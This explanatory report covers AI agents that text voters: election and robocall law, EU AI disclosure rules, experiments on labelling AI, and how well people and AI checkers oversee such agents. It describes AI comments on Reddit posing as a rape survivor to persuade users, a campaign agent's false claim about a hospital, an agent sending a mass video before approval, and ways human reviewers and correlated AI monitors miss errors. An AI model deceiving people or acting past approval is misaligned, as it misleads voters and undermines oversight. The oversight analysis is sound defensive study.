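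Whether a person presses "send" may no longer matter much in deciding if a campaign needs consent to text voters. In 2021, the Supreme Court ruled in *Facebook v. Duguid* that equipment is an autodialer only if it uses a random or sequential number generator. Campaigns usually text people from a list of voters, so an AI agent that sends the first message by itself probably doesn't need consent either. Its later messages are even easier to defend because they answer a voter who has written back. Campaigns should stop texting anyone who replies STOP, but the consent rules don't address whether the agent's answers are accurate.

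### The fake Biden call

Two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary in January 2024, thousands of voters got a call in what sounded like President Biden's voice, urging them to "save" their vote for November. The FCC's *Forfeiture Order* (2024) traces the call to Steve Kramer, a political consultant. He wrote the script and paid an acquaintance $150 to make the recording. He also had the calls display the number of a prominent local Democrat who was running a write-in campaign for Biden.

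| Who | Role | What happened to them |
|---|---|---|
| Steve Kramer, consultant | Wrote the message and ordered 9,581 calls | $6 million FCC fine; acquitted of crimes; $22,500 in civil damages and a ban on similar calls |
| Voice Broadcasting and Life Corporation, vendors | Placed the calls | Settled a civil lawsuit |
| Lingo Telecom, carrier | Put calls onto the phone network | $1 million FCC penalty; settled the lawsuit |
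| ElevenLabs, developer | Made the voice software | Not a target of the fines or the lawsuit |

Kramer's fine, about $626 per call, was for displaying a false phone number with intent to cause harm, an offence that does not depend on what the caller says. If he had displayed his own number, this fine would have had no basis, although he would still have needed consent to use an AI voice.

Lingo's penalty also concerned the number shown on the recipient's screen. Carriers rate how sure they are that a caller is entitled to use that number. Lingo gave 3,978 of the calls its highest rating, relying on Life Corporation's assurance that it had checked its customers' numbers. Under a settlement set out in the FCC's *Order* (2024), Lingo paid $1 million, half of what the agency had first proposed, and agreed to tighten its procedures.

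In June 2025, a jury acquitted Kramer of voter suppression and impersonating a candidate, even though he admitted orchestrating the calls (Associated Press' *New Hampshire jury acquits consultant behind AI robocalls mimicking Biden* (2025)). His lawyers had argued that the primary was not a real election because the national party had not approved it, and that Biden was not a declared candidate.

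Three voters and the League of Women Voters, a voting rights group, also sued. The voters had all recognised the call as fake and voted anyway, so they had lost neither money nor their vote. But the laws set fixed damages per violation: $500 under the federal Act and $1,000 under each of two New Hampshire laws. The U.S. District Court for the District of New Hampshire's *Report and Recommendation* (2025) proposed tripling the total because Kramer had acted deliberately:

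($500 + $1,000 + $1,000) × 3 = $7,500 per voter

Fixed damages let voters win without proving that a message changed their vote, which would usually be impossible. But they deter misconduct only if people sue. Kramer owed three people a total of $22,500, but at $7,500 for each of the 9,581 calls, he would have owed about $72 million.

A judge accepted the recommendation in late 2025. The League of Women Voters said the decision set "critical precedent", but Kramer never appeared in court, so the judge took the allegations against him as true. The court also assumed, without deciding, that private citizens can sue under the Voting Rights Act's ban on intimidating voters, which other courts disagree about. Kramer planned to defy the order, according to Insurance Journal's *Political Consultant Whose AI Robocalls Mimicked Biden Defies Court Order* (2025).

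The case gives little help to the man who was misled about the hospital. The campaign's agent texted him under its real name, didn't imitate anyone and didn't discourage him from voting, so it probably wouldn't have broken any of the rules used against Kramer.

### What regulators did around the 2026 midterms

In August 2026, the Club for Growth, a conservative group, asked the FCC to let political callers use AI voices in calls to cellphones without consent. The proposal required callers to let people opt out and limited them to three calls per person in 30 days. It covered live conversations with AI agents as well as recordings, according to KSAT's *FCC considers allowing more political robocalls before midterms* (2026).

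The group argued that the FCC already allows such calls about package deliveries, bank accounts and doctors' appointments, and that political speech deserves at least equal treatment. The consistency argument is reasonable, but a delivery company has little reason to mislead people about when a package will arrive. Anna Gomez, the only Democrat among the three FCC commissioners, predicted "a tsunami of robocalls and misinformation".

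The FCC said on 20 October that it did not intend to change the rules before the election (Cole, *FCC Making 'Zero' Plans To Ease Political Robocall Rules*, 2026), so the consent requirement still applied when people voted on 3 November. The FCC had not rejected the petition. *Political AI robocalls without consent* (The Dispute Index, 2026) listed it as pending on the day of the announcement.

Ten days after the election, the FCC cut off eight phone companies that had ignored its requests to trace suspected illegal robocalls (Keith, 2026, *FCC Cuts Off 8 Providers for Ignoring Robocall Traceback Requests*). This may make callers like Kramer easier to find, but it did not specifically target AI or political calls.

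The Federal Election Commission, which oversees campaign finance, decided in September 2024 not to write new rules for AI. It said its existing ban on fraudulently claiming to speak for another candidate also applied to AI. But that ban doesn't cover an agent that misstates the record of the candidate it represents. More than half the states also have laws on deepfakes in elections, though a federal judge struck down one of California's in August 2025. These laws mostly concern fake images, audio and video of candidates, so they wouldn't cover a false statement in a text message.

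No federal or state agency appears to have announced a case over what a texting agent told a voter in 2026. Campaigns and vendors hold the transcripts, so outsiders can't tell whether there were no cases because the agents were accurate or because no one checked them.

### Europe's political advertising rules

The European Union's Regulation 2024/900, most of which took effect in October 2025, covers political messages sent "by any means", including those a campaign produces itself. Texts that an AI agent sends to win votes therefore probably count as political advertising. Each advertisement must carry a label that identifies it as political, names its sponsor and the election it concerns, and links to details such as its cost. Fines can reach 6% of annual income or turnover.

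The regulation divides responsibility along the supply chain. The sponsor, usually a candidate, party or outside group, must declare that a message is political. Consultants and vendors must keep records, and whoever publishes the message must make sure it is labeled. The regulation does not require any of them to make sure the message is true.

The rules on personal data could affect AI agents more. To target online political advertising with personal data, a campaign must have collected the data directly from the person and obtained their explicit consent for this use. It also may not profile people using sensitive data, which includes their political opinions. Convos' 0-to-100 support score is such a profile, so a European campaign could not lawfully use it to choose whom an agent messages next. The rules clearly apply to messages sent over the internet, but it is less certain that an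 ordinary text message counts as "online".

In response to the EU's requirements for political advertising, Google announced in November 2024 that it would stop carrying political ads there. Meta followed in July 2025, calling the requirements unworkable. Politicians can still post on Facebook, but they can't pay to have more people see the posts. Campaigns also can't use Meta ads to recruit voters to talk to a chatbot, the method Chen and colleagues used in their American cost estimates. If campaigns turn to private messages instead, journalists and opponents will find it harder to see what the campaigns are telling voters.

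### Is a campaign agent banned or high-risk?

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act bans some forms of manipulation outright, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. It applies both to the vendor that supplies a system and to the campaign that uses it. To fall under the ban, an agent would have to meet all of these conditions:

- It uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
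- These appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision.
- People make a decision they would not otherwise have made.
- This causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

An agent that openly argues for a candidate does not meet the first condition, and the European Commission's guidelines say that lawful persuasion falls outside the ban. The false claim about the hospital comes closer to meeting the conditions. But if it was simply a mistake, it is doubtful that the agent used a deceptive "technique". The man would also have to show that a misinformed vote is a significant harm, and the Act's introduction mentions harm to health and finances in particular. An agent designed to tell an opponent's supporters the wrong election date would be a much stronger case, because those supporters would lose their vote.

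The Act's high-risk category fits better. Annex III includes systems "intended to be used for influencing the outcome of an election" or how people vote. It excludes tools whose output voters never see, such as software that plans a canvasser's route, but that exclusion doesn't cover a texting agent, because voters read what it writes. The Act also exempts some systems that pose little risk, but not systems that profile people, such as those that give voters support scores.

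The Act judges a system's intended purpose partly by what the vendor says in its instructions and marketing. A vendor that promises to win over undecided voters would find it hard to deny that its agent is high-risk, but one that sells an agent for answering questions about polling places would have a better case for denying it. A campaign that instructs a general-purpose chatbot to persuade voters can take on the vendor's duties itself.

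Those duties include assessing risks, testing accuracy, keeping logs and designing the system so that people can oversee it. The campaign would have to assign competent people to oversee it. The developer of the underlying model would mainly have to give the vendor technical information about the model. These rules come closest to requiring an agent to be accurate, but the EU has postponed them from August 2026 to December 2027, so they won't apply in time for France's presidential election in spring 2027.

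### What developers forbid

A developer can forbid campaign agents even where the law allows them. OpenAI's usage policies, revised in October 2025, prohibit political campaigning and lobbying. Anthropic relaxed a similar ban in September 2025 to allow more political writing, but still prohibited deception and targeting voters. Google's policy prohibits misleading claims about democratic processes, but not campaigning itself.

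Developers have enforced these policies at least occasionally. In January 2024, OpenAI suspended the developer behind Dean.Bot, a chatbot that imitated the presidential candidate Dean Phillips, The Washington Post reported. ElevenLabs banned the account that had made the fake Biden recording, according to Bloomberg, but only after the calls had gone out. Both the chatbot and the recording imitated a well-known politician and had attracted press coverage. Developers are much less likely to notice an agent that texts voters privately.

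Enforcement also appears weak. In August 2023, The Washington Post found that ChatGPT would write campaign messages aimed at particular groups of voters, months after OpenAI had banned this. CBS News did not name the models behind the campaign agents it described in 2026. A vendor that ran its persuasion agent on an OpenAI model would seem to violate OpenAI's October 2025 policy, but a voter has no way to find out and no right to enforce the policy. If the vendor ran an open model on its own computers, the developer would have no account to suspend.

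## Must people be told they are talking to a machine, and does it help?

Since August 2026, the European Union has required almost any AI agent that talks with the public to reveal that it is a machine. British businesses must disclose this if it might affect a customer's decision, and American rules vary by state. Almost no rules require an agent to disclose its goal.

Telling people that AI wrote an argument seems to make little difference to how persuasive they find it. But people can be much less willing to buy from a caller, or to talk to one at all, if they are told it is a machine.

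### Europe's duty to disclose

The transparency duties in Article 50 of the EU's AI Act have applied since 2 August 2026. As the law firm Cobalt points out, the EU postponed the Act's high-risk rules that summer but not these duties. The one exception is that systems already on the market have until 2 December to add machine-readable marks to the content they generate.

Article 50 of the EU AI Act requires an agent's supplier, usually the vendor, to design it so that people learn they are dealing with AI no later than their first interaction. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) add that an agent must disclose on whose behalf it is acting. The guidelines aren't binding, and a court could decide that Article 50 only requires an agent to identify itself as AI. Neither the article nor the guidelines require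 an agent to state its aim, although the EU's rules on political advertising require a label and the sponsor's name.

The Commission considers a vague word such as "assistant" insufficient by itself. Many American campaign agents would struggle to meet that standard in Europe. The one that texted Wisconsin voters called itself "a virtual assistant". A Convos demonstration that CBS News tried began with "I'm an Agent from the Trump 2024 team". In another, the agent called itself a "digital assistant" when CBS asked whether it was a campaign worker. Ace Parsi's campaign in West Virginia, by contrast, tells voters at the start that they are texting with a chatbot.

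A vendor can skip the notice only if an average member of the audience would have almost no doubt that they are talking to an AI. The Commission does not allow this exception for agents open to the general public, which includes children and people who know little about AI.

One prominent notice is usually enough, but the Commission expects reminders in riskier conversations, such as those about financial advice or complaints, or those in which someone may become distressed. The woman who told Vector's agent about her parents' racism had been texting for at least half an hour, and may no longer have been thinking about the opening mention of a "digital assistant".

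The disclosure duty doesn't cover messages that a person has properly reviewed and sent as the main participant in the conversation. A charity therefore doesn't have to say that AI drafted its letters if its fundraisers review and send them this way, but it does have to disclose an AI agent that staff only watch, even if they could step in.

Anyone affected can complain to a national regulator. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, or the lower of the two for small companies.

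### When silence misleads in Britain and America

The Competition and Markets Authority tells British businesses to disclose that people are dealing with an AI agent if dealing with AI rather than a person might affect their decisions. Businesses whose agents compare deals should also disclose how the deals are ranked and any links with suppliers. This comes closer than Article 50 to telling people what an agent is meant to achieve.

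American federal law has a similar test. According to DLA Piper's *AI disclosure laws on commercial chatbot interactions are on the rise* (2026), a business will often have to disclose a chatbot if customers wouldn't expect one and it is likely to affect their choices. If sales fall when a business's agent identifies itself as an AI, that is good evidence under either country's test that the business had to disclose the AI.

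Some states have added their own rules:

| State | When a bot's user must disclose it |
|---|---|
| Maine | In any trade with consumers, if they might think the bot is human |
| New Jersey | At the start of any conversation to sell or advertise goods or real estate |
| Utah | When a customer asks, unless the seller has already disclosed it |
| California | When the user intends to mislead people about the bot's identity, in order to deceive them about its message and win a sale or a vote |

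California's law is the only one of the four that covers votes, but it is hard to enforce because it requires proof of two kinds of deception. A campaign could let its agent pose as a volunteer without breaking the law, as long as it didn't mean to deceive anyone about the content of the messages. A bill to strengthen the law passed the Assembly 77–2, but a Senate committee shelved it in August 2025, according to LegiScan's *CA AB410* (2025).

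More than 30 states had passed some kind of law on AI in political advertising by June 2026, according to *AI Restrictions in Political Ads* (2026). But most states don't require campaigns to tell voters that they are texting with AI, CBS News reports. California requires automated calls to include a disclosure when a recorded voice is AI-generated, with penalties of up to $500 per violation, according to Orrick's *U.S. AI Law Tracker*. That rule covers recordings, so it may not apply to an AI agent that composes its answers during the call.

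Campaigns don't always comply with disclosure rules. The Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks election advertising, found 164 political ads made or enhanced with AI, 69% of which did not disclose it. Boston 25 News' *AI ads are popular in the 2026 midterms* reports that 29% of the ads in states with a disclosure law carried a notice, compared with 32% in states without one. Some ads in states with a law may have been exempt or aired before it took effect, so the figures don't show how many campaigns broke the law, but they suggest that the laws changed little. Missing disclosures may be harder to detect in an AI agent's texts, which only the recipient sees, than in public ads.

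### Written arguments keep their force

*Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2025) reports a July 2024 experiment on how readers respond when told that AI wrote an argument. The researchers showed 1,601 Americans a message by GPT-4o in favour of one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. They randomly told participants that an "expert AI model" had written it, that a human policy expert had, or nothing about the author.

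The messages raised support by 9.7 points on average, and by almost exactly the same amount with the AI label as with no label (a difference of 0.1 points, with an interval from −1.7 to 2.0). The label could therefore have removed at most about a sixth of the effect. Of the people who saw the AI label, 95% believed it, so the result wasn't due to people ignoring or doubting the label.

The AI label lowered the effect by about 1 point compared with the human label, which could be due to chance. Among older participants, the difference was 3.1 points. This is weak evidence, because the researchers also tested four other characteristics and found no similar difference, but a campaign that mostly texts older people shouldn't assume that labels don't matter.

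Other studies have found more resistance. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of this research, describes one experiment in which people judged arguments significantly less persuasive when they thought AI had written them. In another, people rated an AI source as less competent but were just as willing to use its advice. These results don't necessarily contradict Gallegos and colleagues', because people can think less of an argument's source and still change their minds.

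An AI can also persuade voters who know it is an AI. In the experiment on American presidential candidates, the chatbots shifted opposing voters' views even though the researchers had told participants that they were talking to AI. The researchers told every participant this, so we can't tell whether the chatbots would have been more persuasive without the disclosure.

### Callers lose their audience

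The best-known evidence that disclosure reduces persuasion comes from *Machines vs. Humans*, a 2019 experiment with loan renewals by Xueming Luo and colleagues. More than 6,200 customers received a sales call from either a chatbot or a human. When the chatbot identified itself as one before the conversation began, purchases fell by about 80%. Customers who knew they were talking to a chatbot were curt and thought it less knowledgeable and less empathetic, although it was as competent as the undisclosed one.

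One explanation for the gap between an 80% loss and no loss is that Gallegos and colleagues paid people to read a message to the end, while someone who gets an unwanted sales call can stop listening. Luo and colleagues found that disclosure made the calls much shorter, but that hang-ups didn't explain the whole result.

The two experiments also differed in how much people had to rely on the speaker. A reader can judge an argument for paying student athletes without knowing who wrote it, but a customer considering a loan has to trust the caller's account of the terms and may want someone to turn to if things go wrong. Gallegos and colleagues similarly expect labels to do more damage to messages that rely on personal stories than to ones that rely on evidence.

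Attitudes towards AI may have changed since 2019 too. The loss was smaller among customers with experience of AI, and far more people have that now. *Identity Disclosure and Anthropomorphism in Voice Chatbot Design* reports a later field experiment in which a truck-sharing platform had a chatbot call 11,000 drivers. Disclosure at the start made them about 11% less likely to respond, a much smaller penalty. But the drivers used the platform to find work, which gave them more reason to stay on the line than someone getting a sales call, so we can't tell from this experiment how much of the penalty has disappeared with time.

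Both studies also found ways for companies to reduce the penalty for disclosure. Luo and colleagues' chatbot lost fewer sales if it identified itself as a chatbot late in the conversation. On the truck-sharing platform, adding filler words and interjections to the chatbot's speech improved results even when it had disclosed that it was a machine. Drivers also told the more human-sounding chatbot more about themselves.

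Late disclosure would violate Article 50 and New Jersey's law, since both require disclosure at the start. Filler words are harder to regulate, because a caller that says it is an AI and then hesitates like a person has met the disclosure requirement, even though the hesitation may make people forget they are talking to an AI.

Nobody appears to have published a similar experiment with campaign texts. Parsi's campaign, which discloses its chatbot, got a larger share of people to talk than Vector reports across all its campaigns. This shows that a campaign can disclose its chatbot and still get replies, but because the campaigns texted different people, disclosure may still reduce the number of replies.

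### The experiment on Reddit

Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich tested AI persuasion on people who did not know they were in an experiment. They chose Change My View, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. They posted more than 1,700 comments written by language models, using accounts that looked like those of ordinary members. The forum's rules prohibited undisclosed AI comments.

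In some comments the AI claimed personal experiences, posing as a rape survivor in one and as a trauma counsellor and a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter in others. For some replies, the researchers first used another model to guess the person's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics from their earlier posts. In their instructions, the researchers falsely told the model that the users had given informed consent.

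The researchers told the forum's moderators about the experiment only after it had ended. They said that they had checked every comment for harm before posting it, that disclosure would have made the study impossible, and that an ethics committee at the university had approved it. The university later said that the committee had called the study exceptionally challenging and had advised the researchers to inform participants as much as possible and to follow the platform's rules, but that this advice wasn't binding.

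The moderators complained to the university, asked it to block publication, and made the experiment public in April 2025. They objected that people came to the forum to talk with other people. The university gave the lead researcher a formal warning, but at first declined to block publication because it considered the risks minimal and the findings important. Reddit's chief legal officer called the experiment morally and legally wrong and announced formal legal demands. The researchers then decided not to publish, and the university said it would review such studies more strictly.

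A draft of the results reported that the AI changed people's minds three to six times as often as human commenters did. Nobody has peer-reviewed this figure, and the researchers didn't randomly assign people to AI or human replies, so it is much weaker evidence than the contests with debaters and canvassers.

The researchers could have tested arguments without inventing a rape survivor, though they were right that people behave differently when they know they are in a study. Such a story persuades people because they believe it happened to the person telling it, so an AI label would have made it unpersuasive. California's bot law wouldn't have helped the people who replied, since nobody was selling anything or seeking votes. The Commission's guidelines, by contrast, list bots on social networks among the systems that must be identified as AI.

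### What disclosure is for

Disclosure has not failed if a sound argument remains convincing after readers learn that a machine wrote it. A label that made people discount every AI-written argument would also make them discount the true ones. Gallegos and colleagues' results would be a strong argument against requiring disclosure if its only purpose were to weaken persuasion.

Disclosure lets people decide whether to have the conversation at all. Customers who turned down a loan after disclosure in Luo and colleagues' experiment were acting on something they cared about, though some probably refused a loan that would have suited them. A company may see the 80% fall in sales as prejudice against a competent chatbot, but it could make those sales only by not telling customers they were talking to one. Disclosing at the end of a call protects sales because customers learn the truth too late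 for it to affect their choice.

People also need to know who will learn what they say. A notice that mentions only a chatbot omits this, and a voter might even reveal more to a machine because she assumes nobody is reading.

Disclosure also lets people complain, especially if an agent says whom it represents. Parsi told CBS News that he personally called everyone who had expressed concern about his campaign's chatbot. The people on Reddit could not object until the researchers revealed what they had done.

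None of this helps people recognise a false claim. Labels don't always work even on images, where the fakery is visible. A North Carolina candidate ran an ad, labelled as AI, that showed his opponent in yoga poses no human body could hold. Her supporters still asked why she had agreed to be filmed, according to Jones Walker's *You Believe What You See, And This Election Is Built Around It* (2026).

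Telling people about a speaker's interests may do more to make them careful than telling them the speaker is a machine. The warning about political bias made ChatGPT less persuasive, although "Sponsored" labels did little to protect people choosing e-books. A campaign's AI agent could begin, "I'm an AI chatbot working to get Ace Parsi elected, and his staff can read this chat." To test this, the campaign could send that opening to a random half of its list and "I'm a digital assistant" to the rest, then compare how many people reply, what they reveal and whether they change their minds.

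## Can people supervise thousands of conversations at once?

People can't supervise a busy AI agent by reading everything it writes. Vector Political's agents have held more than 35,000 conversations with voters. At five minutes each, reading them all would take:

35,000 × 5 minutes ≈ 2,900 hours

That is about a year and a half of full-time work for one person, and a third of the time volunteers might have needed to hold the conversations themselves.

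People can still supervise the system that produces the conversations by restricting what it does, testing it, searching its records and switching it off. These safeguards catch different errors. Having a person approve each message is less reliable than it sounds, although it is the most reassuring safeguard.

### Approving every message

Prior approval lets a reviewer stop any error they recognise before the audience sees it, but it is slow. If the agent writes five messages per conversation and a reviewer spends a minute on each, approving them takes the same 2,900 hours, and every voter has to wait until a reviewer is free.

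Hospitals have tried this on a large scale by having AI draft replies to patients for clinicians to edit and send. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) reports that 75 health workers in New York used only 19.4% of the drafts. The system also drafted replies to the 80% of messages that nobody answered, which gave staff more to read. Patient Care Online's *AI Drafts for Patient Portal Replies* (2026) reported, from an analysis of 146,000 patient conversations at Dartmouth, that drafts often missed clinical context and could add editing work.

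Reviewers also miss errors. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation and disregard evidence against it. Biro and colleagues (2025) tested this by giving 20 primary care doctors 18 patient messages each, with AI-drafted replies. Four of the drafts contained errors, according to PCMed Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*. Doctors sent between 35% and 45% of the faulty drafts unedited, and 75% of the doctors considered the drafts safe, epocrates reports. All but one doctor sent at least one reply containing an error, according to Medical Economics.

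Expertise only partly protects people from following an AI's mistakes. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists graded mammograms after seeing what they believed was an AI's suggestion. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms graded correctly fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among the most experienced.

The largest of these experiments, by Claude's developer Anthropic, tested how people review computer commands rather than messages. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, can ask the user to approve each command before running it. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that 1,053 paid testers worked through such requests, one of which the researchers had replaced with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers blocked it. They blocked about 17% of dangerous commands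 early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

An automatic checker blocked 89% of the same commands. Combining the two would hardly have helped, because people blocked only six commands that the checker had let through:

checker alone = 937 of 1,053 (89.0%)

checker and human = 943 of 1,053 (89.6%)

Anthropic published these results to explain why it was making the checker the default, so it had an interest in the outcome. The testers also had less reason to be careful than people working on their own projects. Even so, the drop over a session is a bad sign for any campaign that expects a volunteer to approve texts all evening.

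Human review has worked better for medical notes. *For the record* cites a study in which it cut clinically significant errors in notes made by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. Clinicians checking such notes may know what the notes should contain, whereas a campaign volunteer may have to look up how a candidate voted. Errors were also common enough that reviewers had good reason to expect them, but when an agent is right 999 times in 1,000, its reviewer spends nearly all their time confirming that nothing is wrong.

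People may supervise better when they make fewer, larger decisions. Anthropic's users rejected only 3% of requests to approve a single command, but 39% of Claude's plans. Plans may need changing more often, which could explain some of the gap. Still, a campaign could get more from a policy director who carefully approves the agent's answers to the 50 most common questions than from a volunteer who glances at every text.

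### Green's case against oversight rules

Ben Green, who studies algorithmic fairness at the University of Michigan, thinks that requiring human review can make matters worse. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) examines 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms. Green argues that people mostly can't provide the oversight these policies expect, and that the policies still make flawed algorithms seem acceptable. An agency can answer doubts about its software by pointing to the person who reviews it, even if that person rarely changes anything.

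Green would put the burden on the institution instead. Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using it at all, show evidence that its proposed oversight works, and submit both to public review.

A campaign could say that "a human reviews our agent's conversations" even if a staff member had read only five of them. Reading five is better than reading none if the campaign would have used the agent anyway. But if voters, donors or the candidate would otherwise have objected, a weak review could lead them to accept an agent they should have rejected.

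Britain's Competition and Markets Authority avoids part of this problem. It tells businesses to have a "human in the loop, actively checking" an agent's decisions, but they remain responsible for the agent even if a reviewer approved what it did, so they can't escape a penalty just by appointing one. A business can still mistake having a reviewer for having a working safeguard, and Green's proposal to demand evidence beforehand would help with that.

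### Approved documents

Vendors often present the knowledge base as the main protection against false claims. The best public evidence on how well this works comes from GOV.UK Chat, a British government chatbot that answers questions using only guidance published on the government's website.

The Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) reports that the chatbot's accuracy rose from 76% in the earliest tests to 90%. The standard was strict, and many of the answers that failed it were incomplete rather than false. But a system with official sources, expert testers and about three years of development still failed on about one answer in ten. The chatbot's restrictions also leave 12% of the questions within its scope unanswered.

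LITRG, which provides tax guidance for people on low incomes, tested the chatbot in May 2026 and reported the results in *The new GOV.UK chatbot* (2026). When asked whether someone would owe capital gains tax after giving a house to their sister, the chatbot answered that they would not. In fact, tax may be due, because the law generally treats a gift as a sale at market value. The chatbot also answered that a person with a £33,000 pension would not have to repay their winter heating payment, but that depends on their total income, which the question didn't mention. Even if every page in the knowledge base was correct, a person relying on these answers could have got an unexpected tax bill.

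An agent that makes such errors may still be more accurate than the people it replaces. *Canada Revenue Agency Contact Centres* (2025), by the Auditor General of Canada, reports that when auditors phoned the tax agency with general questions, its staff answered accurately 17% of the time on individual taxes, 54% on business taxes and 56% on benefits. The auditors also put six questions to the agency's chatbot, Charlie, which got two right, while other public AI tools got five right. Six questions are too few to rank the systems, and the British and Canadian tests differed.

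### Limits on promises and spending

Some limits work regardless of what an AI agent writes. If a shop's checkout accepts only discount codes created by staff, a customer can't use an 80% discount the agent invented. A shop can let its agent approve refunds of up to £50 and send larger claims to an employee. It also needs a limit on the total refunded, because 2,000 mistaken refunds of £50 would cost £100,000.

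A fundraising agent could need a person's approval before sending any message to more than 50 donors at once. That rule would have held back the year-end video that Scarlet, the Illinois Institute of Technology's agent, sent before its supervisor had seen it.

These limits are cheap and reliable, but customers with large, valid claims have to wait. The limits also can't stop a statement unless it triggers a payment or a mass mailing. For example, a spending limit wouldn't prevent a campaign's agent from telling a voter that the candidate saved the local hospital.

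### A second model that checks replies

Organisations may turn to AI checkers when their staff can't keep up. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) followed one company as the number of proposed changes to its software grew. The share reviewed by people fell from 89% to 68%, while the share reviewed by AI rose from about 19% to 84%. The company accepted about the same proportion of changes as before, but that doesn't show whether more of the accepted changes contained faults.

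Suppose an agent writes 100,000 messages, 100 of which contain a serious error. A checker catches 90% of the errors and wrongly flags 2% of the sound messages:

true alarms = 100 × 0.90 = 90

false alarms = 99,900 × 0.02 ≈ 2,000

Only about one alarm in 23 is real. At two minutes each, a person can check all the alarms in about 70 hours, compared with nearly 1,700 hours to read all the messages at a minute each. But they will spend most of those 70 hours dismissing false alarms. If dismissing alarms becomes a habit and they dismiss half the real ones too, they will catch 45 errors instead of 90.

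The alternative is to have software block every flagged message and make the agent write another. A false alarm then takes no staff time and causes only a short delay and perhaps a less helpful answer. Government Digital Service's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) explains that GOV.UK Chat uses checks both before and after it writes an answer. During its pilots, its safeguards stopped all 508 attempts to trick it into giving inappropriate or harmful answers. That is a good result against deliberate abuse, but it doesn't show how well the safeguards handle ordinary questions, such as the one about the house given to a sister.

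A strict checker can also block an agent's true statements. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) examined 4,551 judgments by AI models checking whether work followed rules. Elaborate accounts of how someone had done the work made some models confidently reject correct work, though they didn't make the models miss errors. A deployer therefore needs to measure both how many errors its checker catches and how many sound messages it blocks.

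Adding more checkers helps less than one might expect, because AI models make many of the same mistakes. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had ten AI judges decide which of two answers was better. They measured how closely the judges' errors matched, on a scale where 0 means the errors are unrelated and 1 means they are identical. The average was 0.206, which they used to estimate how many independent judges the ten were worth:

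effective number = number of judges ÷ (1 + (number of judges − 1) × average correlation)

10 ÷ (1 + 9 × 0.206) ≈ 3.5

More accurate models were less independent. Three leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI chose correctly 91–93% of the time, but made the same error 7.7 times as often as they would have by chance. If two checkers each missed 8% of errors and their mistakes were unrelated, only 0.64% of errors would get past both. At 7.7 times that rate, about 5% would, so the second checker would catch little more than a third of the errors the first one missed.

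*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that models make more similar mistakes as they become more capable. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were particularly similar among models from the same developer. Buying the checker from another company may therefore help, though Hossain and colleagues' three models all came from different companies. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found shared errors even between language models and another type of AI judge.

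Ordinary software used as a checker is less likely than a second language model to make the same mistakes as the model that wrote the message. It can compare a date, price or discount code with the shop's database, but it can't check whether a message describes a candidate's record fairly. Neither kind of checker helps if the database or the approved documents are wrong.

### How many conversations to read afterwards

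Later review doesn't delay the agent, but by then someone has read the error. The deployer also has to decide how many transcripts to read. Suppose 1 in 1,000 of the 35,000 conversations contains a serious error, so there are 35 in all. The chance that a random sample of *n* conversations includes at least one of them is:

1 − 0.999ⁿ

If 1 in 1,000 of 35,000 conversations contains a problem, a reviewer who reads a 1% sample of 350 has about a 30% chance of finding at least one. A reviewer who finds nothing wrong has learned very little. To have a 95% chance of finding one, they would have to read about 3,000 conversations.

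| Share of conversations with the error | Chance that 350 include one | Sample needed for a 95% chance | Time to read that sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 30% | 3,000 | 250 hours |
| 1 in 100 | 97% | 300 | 25 hours |
| 1 in 50 | 99.9% | 150 | 12.5 hours |

These figures apply only if the reviewer notices every error. A reviewer who notices half has a 16% chance of finding a 1-in-1,000 error in 350 conversations, and would need to read about 6,000 for a 95% chance. Finding one error also doesn't help the other 34 people affected.

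Small samples are better at finding shared faults, which have a single cause and mislead more people because they recur in many conversations. Human canvassers each make their own mistakes, but an agent works from one set of documents and instructions. If those misstate how the candidate voted on the hospital, everyone who asks may get the wrong answer. If 2% of voters ask, the error could mislead 700 people, but a sample of 350 conversations will include about seven of theirs. The reviewer is almost certain to find the fault, and correcting one document can fix it for everyone who asks later.

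They are bad at finding shared faults that only show up in unusual conversations, such as when someone asks in Spanish about voting by post. Asking the agent that question directly is more efficient. Staff can write a few hundred such questions and put them to the agent before launch and again whenever someone changes the documents, the instructions or the model. Repeating the test costs almost nothing, unlike retesting a hundred canvassers.

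Testing a checker is similar. In the earlier example, the checker misses ten errors among about 98,000 unflagged messages, and a reviewer would have to read about 25,000 of those messages to have a 95% chance of seeing one. Staff can test the checker much faster by writing 200 messages with errors in them and counting how many it catches. If it catches 90%, the true rate is probably within about 4 points of that, at least for errors like the ones staff thought of.

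### What auditors found at a call centre

Sampling also works only if the reviewers assess the conversations well. Canada's tax agency reviewed more than 132,000 calls in 2024–25, about 1.3% of the 10.4 million its staff answered. That is an enormous sample by the calculation above. The reviews took more than 130,000 hours, or about an hour per call.

The Auditor General of Canada checked some of these reviews and found that the reviewers had missed errors and omissions. In the auditors' sample of business tax calls, the agency's reviewers had rated every call accurate and complete, but the auditors considered only 90% of them accurate and 50% complete. In one case, a reviewer had assessed only one answer and marked the whole call accurate, although the other answers were wrong.

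The agency had reported accuracy and quality rates above 87% since 2019, compared with 17–56% in the auditors' own test calls. The figures aren't fully comparable, because the auditors asked only general questions, which make up about a fifth of the calls staff answer. But the gap is a good reason to have someone outside the team test an agent.

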